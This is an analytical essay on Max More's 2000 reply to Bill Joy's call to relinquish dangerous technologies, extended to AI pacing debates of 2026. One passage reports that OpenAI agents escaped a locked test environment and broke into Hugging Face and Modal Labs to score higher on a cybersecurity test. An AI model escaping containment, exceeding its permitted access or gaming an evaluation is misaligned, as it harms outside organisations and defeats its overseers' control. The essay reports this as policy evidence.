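# Max More's "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future": The Reply to Bill Joy

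## Bill Joy's proposal and the occasion of More's reply

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that humanity should give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because it could lead to human extinction. Joy called this policy relinquishment. Max More, a philosopher and president of the Extropy Institute, replied in May that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical.

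Joy's essay was the cover story of *Wired*, a magazine better known for celebrating new technology. When the issue went on sale, the journalist John Markoff (2000) reported that warnings like Joy's had until then come mostly from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy, by contrast, had written an early version of the Unix operating system, helped develop the Java programming language and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology.

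### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record of predicting and building things. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, enough for the intelligent machines Kurzweil expected.

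Joy's argument starts from the possibility that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortened to GNR, could all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, one self-copying machine can become many. Joy knew the problem from computer networking, where a runaway message can at worst bring down a network. A runaway replicator in the physical world could do far more damage. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from the same year, he compared uncontrolled replication to influenza, in which one person's sneeze eventually causes harm out of all proportion to the act.

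Joy associated each technology with a particular disaster. For genetics, it was the "white plague", a phrase from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, creates a disease that kills selectively. For robotics, it was a machine that could make improved copies of itself, which would amount to a rival species. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans facing superior robots to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north.

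The nanotechnological disaster Joy feared was "grey goo". Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous, had imagined assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply. Some might also build copies of themselves. Drexler warned that tough, self-copying artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. Joy repeated the warning and added that a simple laboratory accident might set off the disaster.

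Joy's next premise was that small groups, or even individuals, would hold a destructive power that only states had held before. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale facilities. Joy thought GNR technologies would require only knowledge, which is easy to copy, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". In the interview with Walker, he explained that biology and nanotechnology were becoming computational sciences, and that as they did so the barrier to entry would fall until it vanished. He also said he worried less about film villains than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. This matters for the dispute with More because keeping a technology in responsible hands does little to prevent accidents by responsible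 people.

Joy did not himself estimate how likely these dangers were. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither figure is a measurement, and Leslie's covers extinction in general. But Joy's argument depends only on the claim that the danger is large enough to justify heavy sacrifices, not on either figure.

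Joy reached his proposal by ruling out the alternatives. He argued that leaving Earth would abandon most people, and that the same technologies would probably follow the emigrants. Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a shield might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would meet "similar difficulties", because they could not be ready in time and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, by which he meant holding back excessively dangerous technologies by restricting the search for some of the knowledge behind them.

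Joy argues by elimination but considers few alternatives, which weakens his argument. He discusses government regulation, the obvious middle course, only in an endnote. He also treats shields unevenly. He makes a specific objection to Drexler's, but for genetics and robotics he only asserts his conclusion, in two sentences. He supplies some of the missing argument in the Walker interview, where he said in effect that an attacker needs one virus that works, while a defender has to stop every virus, including those nobody has seen yet. Whether defences can keep up is central to More's first argument.

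### What relinquishment would have involved

Joy proposed relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies but did not name one line of research that should stop. He thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care, so he does not seem to have wanted a ban on genetic engineering. In his reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More nevertheless read the proposal in its broadest form, as a call to give up all three fields along with "all associated fields". Kurzweil, by contrast, wrote in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), the magazine's July selection of letters about the essay, that he and Joy both wanted technology to progress and that any disagreement was over the "granularity" of relinquishment. Kurzweil favoured a fine-grained version, which gives up specific dangerous designs or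 practices while the field goes on. Joy's text leaves room for either reading, so it is hard to blame More entirely for choosing the broader one.

Joy was more definite about enforcement, which he said would require a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical sites. Companies would have to open up proprietary work, presumably in return for new intellectual property protections. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Joy acknowledged that the loss of privacy and freedom of action would be considerable, and he expected strong resistance to it.

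Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. As Joy told it, the reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so a country is safer if it never develops them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 wrote the renunciation into treaties. Whether countries complied with the 1972 convention bears directly on More's claim that relinquishment cannot work. Even on Joy's own account, though, the precedent fits GNR technologies poorly. He wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and GNR technologies, unlike the weapons programmes, were mainly commercial and did not divide neatly into civilian and military uses.

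Joy himself told Markoff, in a telephone interview in the week before publication, that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. His essay also makes relinquishment depend on humanity first agreeing, as a species, on where it is going and why, a condition that More seized on.

### More and the Extropy Institute

More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then, according to Max More's website, received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Southern California in 1995. In 1988 he and a friend known as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. Ben Goertzel's critical history, *The Extropian Creed*, gives its print run as 50 copies. An email list, conferences and the Extropy Institute grew up around the magazine. By 2000 the Institute was a small non-profit and the main meeting place for transhumanists, people who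 believe that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing.

"Extropy" was coined as a counterpart to entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), the version of the movement's creed current when More answered Joy, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians wanted to increase it. Their principles included perpetual progress, practical optimism and an open society, and their politics leaned libertarian. A hostile press found them easy to caricature. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

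More's creed was strongly opposed to Joy's proposal. Joy feared that machines might replace humanity, or that people who merged with machines would stop being human, while More had described humanity as a transitory stage in the evolution of intelligence and looked forward to the next one. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge, but More had written that the "coercive suppression of bad ideas" is more dangerous than the bad ideas themselves. However, the same document favours "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so More could accept much of Joy's worry without accepting his remedy.

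### The reply and its missing part

More's essay appeared on the Institute's website, Extropy.org, on 7 May 2000, the date also given in *extropian papers*, Nanotechnology Now's online reading list. On 18 May, More sent a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), to the media and the extropians' mailing list. It presented Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies in the rebuttal. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, republished the essay in February 2001. The copy there is dated 21 February in the heading and 26 February in the note on its publication history.

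The essay has two parts, one for each objection. In the first, the Extropy Institute essay, More argues that six billion people will never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits, and that restraint by some would leave the advantage with the less scrupulous. He concludes that open societies should speed up and work on defences. In the second, he argues that relinquishment would prolong disease, ageing and death for billions, and that survival is in any case not the highest value. He dismisses genetic engineering, one of Joy's three technologies, in a sentence, calling it an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. The physicist Freeman Dyson took the opposite view in the letters that Wired printed that July. He thought it obvious that the real threat to human existence came from biotechnology and not from nanotechnology.

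More also raised a third objection to relinquishment, that it "would result in authoritarian control while still failing to achieve its purpose", but left it for a separate response. He did the same with Joy's remarks about losing our humanity. Neither response seems to have appeared. The Nanotechnology Now list, last updated in 2015, includes two other papers by More, but neither is a second reply to Joy. When More and Vita-More collected the movement's main texts in *The Transhumanist Reader* in 2013, the chapter they chose on relinquishment was by Kurzweil.

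Other people made the deferred argument that summer. John Gilmore, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, wrote to Wired that a worldwide police state could hunt down people who studied forbidden technologies, and that this "would work about as well as the drug war". Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, expected no consensus unless a disaster came first, and concluded that only a global totalitarian regime could seriously delay the technologies. More's essay contains parts of the same argument, such as a remark that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. But he never worked out how much coercion Joy's inspections would need, or why they would fail even with it. This is a real gap, because the loss of liberty is the drawback that Joy had openly conceded.

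### Had Joy read the field?

Before making either argument, More accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance". Joy had attended a 1989 conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare for nanotechnology, but according to More he otherwise showed no sign of having read or heard the people who had spent years on these questions. He gave the institute no credit for its work on the dangers, and he never discussed Kurzweil's scenario, in which people gradually absorb the new technology so that no separate race of machines displaces them.

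Joy's essay contradicts most of this. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and again before writing, and he discussed both its chapter on dangers and its proposed shield. He wrote that Drexler had anticipated many of the technical and political problems, and had started the Foresight Institute for that reason. Two of his endnotes cite Foresight material, including a paper on regulating nanotechnology. He also described Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines, which he said *The Age of Spiritual Machines* set out elegantly, and objected that the result would probably not be human. Even if More thinks the objection is poor, Joy did discuss the idea. More mentions, a few paragraphs after the accusation, that Joy had read Kurzweil's book. More also got the founding anecdote wrong. The conversation in the bar was between Kurzweil and Searle, and Joy knew Moravec's views from a book.

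Readers on More's own side had noticed this. On 13 March, Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, told the extropians' list that Joy's essay was "thoughtful, informed" and that much of it paralleled Drexler. Four days later, Vita-More (2000), in *Imagination Redux*, a scornful reply to the man she called "kill-Joy", acknowledged that he had taken on Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler by name. More complained that the Extropy Institute had never heard from Joy before publication, which may well be true. But the two men had a way to communicate afterwards. On 14 March, More (2000) wrote in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* that he had not yet read the essay, that he and Joy were both on a private *Wired* email list where a discussion of it was starting, and that he would join in. His reply, published nearly eight weeks later, still contained the errors.

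The narrower complaint that Joy answered rather little of the literature on precautions is justified, though he had read a fair amount about the dangers. He called some of Drexler's safeguards naive without saying which, and gave a reason only against the shield. He did not discuss proposals that More thought important, such as designing nanomachines to stop working when deprived of an uncommon ingredient, and he did not mention any extropian writing.

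Joy also expected people who knew about the dangers to tell him that experts had already covered all this and that his worries were "old hat". He granted that the literature existed but asked whether it had reached anyone outside the field. The July letters suggest that it had not reached many readers. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a disappointed extropian counted 85 respondents in those letters and found most of them favourable to Joy, often simply because he had raised the subject. The sample is poor, since the editors who chose the letters had also put the essay on their cover.

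## The argument that relinquishment cannot work

More's practical objection to relinquishment comes down to four claims:

1. Relinquishment works only if nearly everyone complies.
2. They will not comply, because the technologies promise large medical, economic and military gains. Nuclear weapons spread even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect.
3. If only some comply, the responsible disarm and leave the power to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".
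4. Open societies should therefore develop the technologies faster and build defences against their misuse.

To show that attempting a worldwide ban would do harm, and not only that it would fail, More needs the claim that partial relinquishment disarms responsible people. He would also have to show that acceleration is safe, which does not follow from the failure of restraint.

### Who would have to comply

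More wrote that Joy's plan rested on the assumption that "we could agree, as a species" to hold back. But Joy stated the agreement as a condition. His sentence begins with "if", and he warned that without such agreement he could easily imagine an arms race over GNR technologies. This correction does not help Joy much, because a policy is useless if nobody can meet its condition, and he offered little beyond wider discussion and the ethics of the Dalai Lama as a way to meet it.

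More also exaggerates when he says that all six billion people would have to agree. Treaties bind governments, and only people able to build a dangerous technology have to refrain from building it. How many people that is depends on the technology. Joy feared GNR technologies because knowledge alone would be enough to use them. If he is right, the number of possible violators is enormous, and inspectors would have no rare material such as uranium to look for. The ease of misuse that Joy gives as a reason for a ban would also make the ban less likely to work.

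Joy partly saw this, writing that ideas cannot go back in the box once they are out and that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast. His proposal makes most sense before a capability exists, when only a few laboratories could develop it.

### The record of restraint

More's nuclear example is weaker than he suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. But governments slowed the spread largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, and Joy expected GNR technologies to need no such rare materials. The nuclear record therefore suggests that restraint can work when a technology needs materials that governments can control, but it is little evidence about technologies that don't.

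Biological weapons are a better test, and Joy chose them himself as his "shining example of relinquishment". The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and was one of its three depositary governments. Around the same time it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Neither Joy nor More mentions it, although Joy's endnote on the treaties cites Matthew Meselson, the biologist whose team traced a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk to a military plant. The programme would have supported More's argument better than nuclear weapons did.

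The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Joy took some comfort from diplomats' work on verifying compliance, but in July 2001, fifteen months after his essay, the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol, partly to protect commercial secrets and its biodefence research. Joy had predicted this kind of conflict between verification and proprietary information. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done better. Its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023, although Syria used sarin after joining.

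People sometimes forgo a technology when its benefits are small. More complained that President Clinton and other leaders had moved to ban human cloning without thinking clearly about it. A quarter of a century later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned human, even though no worldwide treaty forbids it. More's prediction of non-compliance is therefore much stronger for technologies with large benefits or military uses than for others.

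### Does partial restraint disarm the responsible?

More called unilateral relinquishment "unilateral disarmament" and hoped that Joy would not become the Neville Chamberlain of twenty-first-century technology. The Soviet programme is also a test of this argument. For about twenty years the United States had no biological weapons while its main rival ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. This was the kind of partial relinquishment More feared, but the disaster did not happen. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and President Nixon kept defensive research going when he renounced biological weapons in 1969. The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died after the leak at Sverdlovsk.

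That is only one case, and it concerns a state. Joy worried most about small groups with no territory to lose, and deterrence would do little against them. But the case shows that a country can give up a weapon and still be protected, and that a country that keeps a dangerous technology may be the first to suffer from it.

### Attack and defence

More wanted open societies to develop defences against nanotechnology, faster ways to decode and deactivate engineered pathogens, and ways to limit runaway AI. He did not answer Joy's objections that shields would come too late and that building them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Joy also drew on the history of missile defence, quoting the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let through only a few percent of missiles, but that the technology for a total defence would produce even worse weapons as a by-product.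 Letting through a few percent matters even more when the weapon can copy itself.

Kurzweil did offer evidence for defence in *Promise and Peril* (2000), his October reply to Joy, using computer viruses as a test case. People had feared that these self-copying programs would destroy the networks they spread through, but an "immune system" of countermeasures had kept the damage, by his estimate, to much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that a lethal threat would provoke a far more intense response.

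The Covid-19 pandemic later tested that reply. Governments and companies responded about as intensely as Kurzweil could have hoped, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. By then about 1.5 million people had died by official counts. An engineered pathogen might spread as fast and kill a much larger share of those it infects. So even an intense response can come too late. But Joy's argument is weaker against defences that work without identifying the pathogen, such as air filtration and good masks.

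More is right that such defences are worth building. But developing everything faster also gives attackers their tools sooner, and he gives no reason to expect the defences to be ready first.

### Kurzweil's middle position

Kurzweil opposed abandoning whole fields for reasons similar to More's. He regarded nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturisation across many unconnected projects. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. But he thought "relinquishment at the right level" was part of a responsible answer.

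One was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. The other was a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Under the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a replicator would have to get those instructions from a secure central server. If one escaped or began to multiply out of control, the operator could end the copying by no longer sending the instructions. Kurzweil acknowledged that the method cannot work in biology as it stands, because living cells carry their instructions in their DNA. He hoped nanotechnology might one day replace the DNA.

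These measures protect against accidents far better than against attacks, since someone who wants a runaway replicator will build the instructions into it. In his letter to *Wired*, which *Responses to Joy in Wired* quotes, Kurzweil wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would buy time to develop defences. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement, so his position threatens privacy in some of the same ways that made Joy's unattractive. In the same set of letters, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said he distrusted any relinquishment whose enforcers would have to keep the forbidden technology themselves.

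Kurzweil's argument also has some internal tension. He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as saying that society cannot discard the bad parts of technology and keep the good, and agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled. Yet fine-grained relinquishment works only if some of the risks can be separated from the benefits. Kurzweil implicitly answers that they are entangled in a field as a whole but can be separated in particular designs. This is plausible for nanotechnology. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, in which case giving them up would sacrifice almost nothing.

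More accepted much of this. In the Extropy Institute essay, he says that Merkle's design and similar proposals can reduce the risk of accidents, and he accepts voluntary relinquishment of "inherently dangerous means" where safer paths exist. But he expects careless or malevolent developers to refuse even that, and gives this as the reason to accelerate. So he disagrees only slightly with Kurzweil, and his disagreement with Joy is largely about whether relinquishment should be compulsory and how much it should cover.

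### The 1918 genome and mirror life

Joy and Kurzweil agreed on a case in October 2005, after American scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed some 50 million people in 1918 and the government had put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* article, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected to publishing the genome. In an extract on the mailing list Politech, they proposed a compromise in which scientists could publish specific insights, such as a mutation that might help explain the virus's virulence, without the complete genome. They also called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications and, in a passage that the Foresight Institute reprinted, for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses.

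The article combines Joy's restriction of knowledge with More's investment in defence, and Kurzweil, whom More had counted as an ally, endorsed both. It came too late to stop the genome's publication, which a US advisory board on biosecurity had reviewed and supported. The genome is still public and nobody is known to have misused it. That is mildly reassuring, but twenty years without a known incident is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and making a virus from its published sequence has become cheaper since.

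Their concern fits current opinion better than More's dismissal of genetic engineering. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next century at about 1 in 30. Among the specific risks he listed, only AI ranked higher, at 1 in 10. These figures are one careful person's judgements, but few people who study such risks would now rank engineered pathogens below nanotechnology. More did better on AI, which he took seriously when few people did. The two dangers have partly merged, since AI companies now test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

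Biologists have since proposed a relinquishment too, in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, which Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues published in *Science* in December 2024. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise many invaders by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. The group, which included scientists who had been working towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support the attempt, unless strong evidence emerges that they would be safe.

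This is an unusually pure form of Joy's policy, since the scientists propose to leave a line of research alone because its product could be catastrophic. It is also fine-grained, because they want work to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may make durable medicines. It even meets More's two conditions, since it is voluntary so far and there are safer ways to get most of the benefits. More's advice to accelerate would be bad here, because making a mirror bacterium to study defences would create the hazard.

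Mirror life is a favourable case for relinquishment, however, because nobody has yet had to turn down a large and immediate gain. In 2024 the authors thought the capability was at least a decade away, few laboratories could attempt it, and a weapon that threatens everyone's crops and immune systems has little military appeal.

### Artificial intelligence in 2026

Restraint is especially hard with AI because the gains are immediate and enormous. But Joy did not foresee that training the most capable models would take huge data centres full of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. For now, this makes AI harder to develop in secret and more like nuclear weapons than like the technologies Joy described, which require only knowledge.

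The strictest current proposal relies on this bottleneck and comes from a former critic of Joy. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, a message to the extropians' list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that Joy's threats were "more or less real" but called his remedies "unworkable". He was then a research fellow at an institute that hoped to build a superintelligence friendly to humans, but by 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares proposed a treaty that would put advanced chips under international monitoring, with a threshold perhaps as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. States would enforce the treaty, if necessary by bombing a data centre that violated it. The proposal goes well beyond anything in Joy's essay, though it covers only one technology.

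Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of unilateral disarmament by arguing that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so whoever builds one dies along with everyone else, and the unscrupulous gain nothing by going ahead. More's argument depends on the builder ending up with a weapon. Governments would have little motive to cheat if they came to share Yudkowsky's view. But any that believed they could control the system would have a strong motive, and the non-compliance More predicts would then defeat the treaty unless enforcement worked.

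The same prediction is also a problem for the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Because the ban is conditional and covers only superintelligence, it would sacrifice less than Joy's proposal as More reads it. But the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban.

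A recent incident provides some direct evidence on whether building first protects anyone. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But More had justified acceleration by the need to defend against "attacks and accidents from outside our sphere of influence", and this accident came from inside a leading company in an open society. Winning a race reduces the danger only if the winner can control the result better than the loser could have, and racing may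 leave both less able to control it.

More's partial answer was that people should integrate machines into human bodies and institutions as the machines develop, so that no separate rival arises. Economic integration has advanced far, but biological integration has not, and companies are building the most capable systems as separate agents.

The proposals with most support inside the industry ask for AI development to be slowed rather than abandoned. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, acknowledges that each company and country faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), counted 1,224 signatures from employees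 of frontier AI companies. The signatories in effect accept More's account of why restraint fails and treat it as a problem to solve. His premises are consistent with asking for such tools, though they may imply that nobody will use them. Soares complained that the letter was too mild, and that security measures would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

The chief executive of Anthropic went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators resemble the inspectors Joy wanted, and they face the same problem of commercial secrecy. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)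 called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because its benefits are so large. Yet in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), his company had asked the leading laboratories to consider a globally coordinated temporary pause or slowdown.

Amodei therefore accepts More's fear of disarmament but rejects his conclusion that open societies should speed up. This position is consistent as long as the democracies are ahead. A group of companies with a lead can use some of it for safety without the agreement of six billion people, so More's objection that relinquishment needs near-universal compliance does not rule out a short delay. It would rule out a long one, because the lead would run out and everything would then depend on China. A central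 question is therefore how long the companies can delay before they lose their lead. More treats restraint as all or nothing and does not raise this question.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that competition does limit what one company will do alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. More's premises would lead one to expect less restraint from a company in a race, but these steps are much less than Anthropic says is needed.

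Critics of voluntary restraint want governments to change those incentives. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technology follows money and regulation changes where the money is. This is a fair reply to More, who treats the motives for non-compliance as fixed. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework.

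The federal government has so far obtained an agreement closer to More's position. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

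## The argument that relinquishment is unethical

More thought that he and Joy disagreed partly about facts and partly about basic values. His ethical case accordingly makes two arguments, that relinquishment would do more harm than good and that survival alone is not enough. He does not separate them, although evidence about the risks could overturn the first and would have little bearing on the second.

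### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is the best bet even for someone with no evidence either way, because believing requires little sacrifice and may bring an eternal reward. In his Extropy Institute essay, More compares Joy's "implicit calculus" to this wager. He accepts that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically reduced the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice. But he denies that either condition holds, and thinks that Joy, like Pascal, has set up the choice to favor his own conclusion.

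More's test amounts to an inequality. Relinquishment is worthwhile if

Δp × V > C

where Δp is the amount by which it reduces the probability of extinction, V is the value that extinction would destroy, and C is the value of the benefits that people would forgo.

The comparison is a little unfair to Joy. Pascal had no evidence that God was likely to exist, so he needed an infinite reward, which outweighs any finite loss however small the probability. At the 30 percent risk that Joy cited, the lives of everyone on Earth are a large enough stake for his argument. Joy also acknowledged that the benefits were large, writing that the technologies offered "untold promise" and that genetic engineering might soon treat or cure most diseases.

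But the comparison with Pascal does raise a real difficulty. A standard objection to his wager is that some other god might punish believers, so belief could be dangerous too. Relinquishment could also be dangerous, if More is right that it would disarm the responsible. In that case Δp is zero or negative, and there is no need to count the forgone benefits, since nobody should give up anything for a policy that doesn't make them safer. The ethical argument therefore matters only if relinquishment would reduce the risk at least a little.

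### Serial extinction

More wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, "one by one". He called ageing and death a "serial extinction". He thought people accept it because it has always been with them and has seemed inevitable. He predicted that later generations would be horrified that crowds had protested against genetically modified crops while nobody demonstrated for anti-ageing research.

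Dying of old age may be as great a loss to the person as dying in a catastrophe, as the phrase "serial extinction" fairly implies. But extinction also prevents anyone from being born. According to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), 63 million people died in 2025 and 132 million were born. A species can continue indefinitely even though all its members die, so "serial extinction" is misleading unless future people count for nothing.

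More also considers what people would lose under the broadest possible relinquishment. He writes that Joy would stop progress in robotics and AI, and adds, "Too bad for those now regaining hearing and sight thanks to implants." People would lose far less from fine-grained relinquishment, such as giving up mirror bacteria.

### How large a cut in risk would justify a delay?

Suppose that a technology would end all human deaths, that relinquishment would postpone it by exactly one year, and that only people now alive count. The delay would result in 63 million deaths, and extinction in about 8.2 billion. The first number is 0.77 percent of the second, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.77 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.23 percent. The UN projections for 2026 in *All countries*, a table from the French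 demographic institute INED, give the same ratio, with 7.7 deaths per thousand people.

The assumption that the technology would end all deaths does most of the work. No medicine prevents every accident or murder, and a new treatment takes years to reach everyone. The break-even point falls quickly under less generous assumptions:

| What the technology would do | Cut in extinction risk that balances a one-year delay |
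|---|---|
| End all deaths | 0.77 points |
| End half of them | 0.38 points |
| Have a one-in-ten chance of ending them all | 0.08 points |
| Give each person ten more years | 0.15 points |

The last row assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 50 with the technology. Someone who dies during the delay loses ten years, while everyone would lose all 50 in an extinction, so the break-even point is a fifth of 0.77.

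The same method gives a rough idea of how much harm broad relinquishment in 2000 would have done by now. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented up to 20 million deaths in their first year. Many, but not all, of those vaccines relied on genetic engineering. Even if all of them had, cutting extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point would have offset the loss. Losing cancer drugs and other treatments would add to the harm, but no treatment has yet stopped people from ageing, which was by far the largest benefit More expected.

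### Bostrom's surgery

Joy's relinquishment has no end date, and a permanent ban is much worse for people now alive than a year's delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of AI widely known, applies this argument to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive is going to die anyway, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

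Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence made everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old is today, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everybody, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any *x* below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33 percent if people could expect only 60 more years.

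People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a steady rate *r*, and the yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, Bostrom's simplest model gives the best delay as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

He finds that it is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

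However, this model gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but the wrong death rate. Only 0.77 percent of people actually die each year, because most of the world is fairly young. The simplification doesn't matter when the choice is between now and never, but it makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about eight months. With the actual death rate it is 11 years, or nearer ten if the present population's aging during the wait is included. His more elaborate models keep the 2.5 percent, so the case for haste is weaker than his results suggest, even for people now alive.

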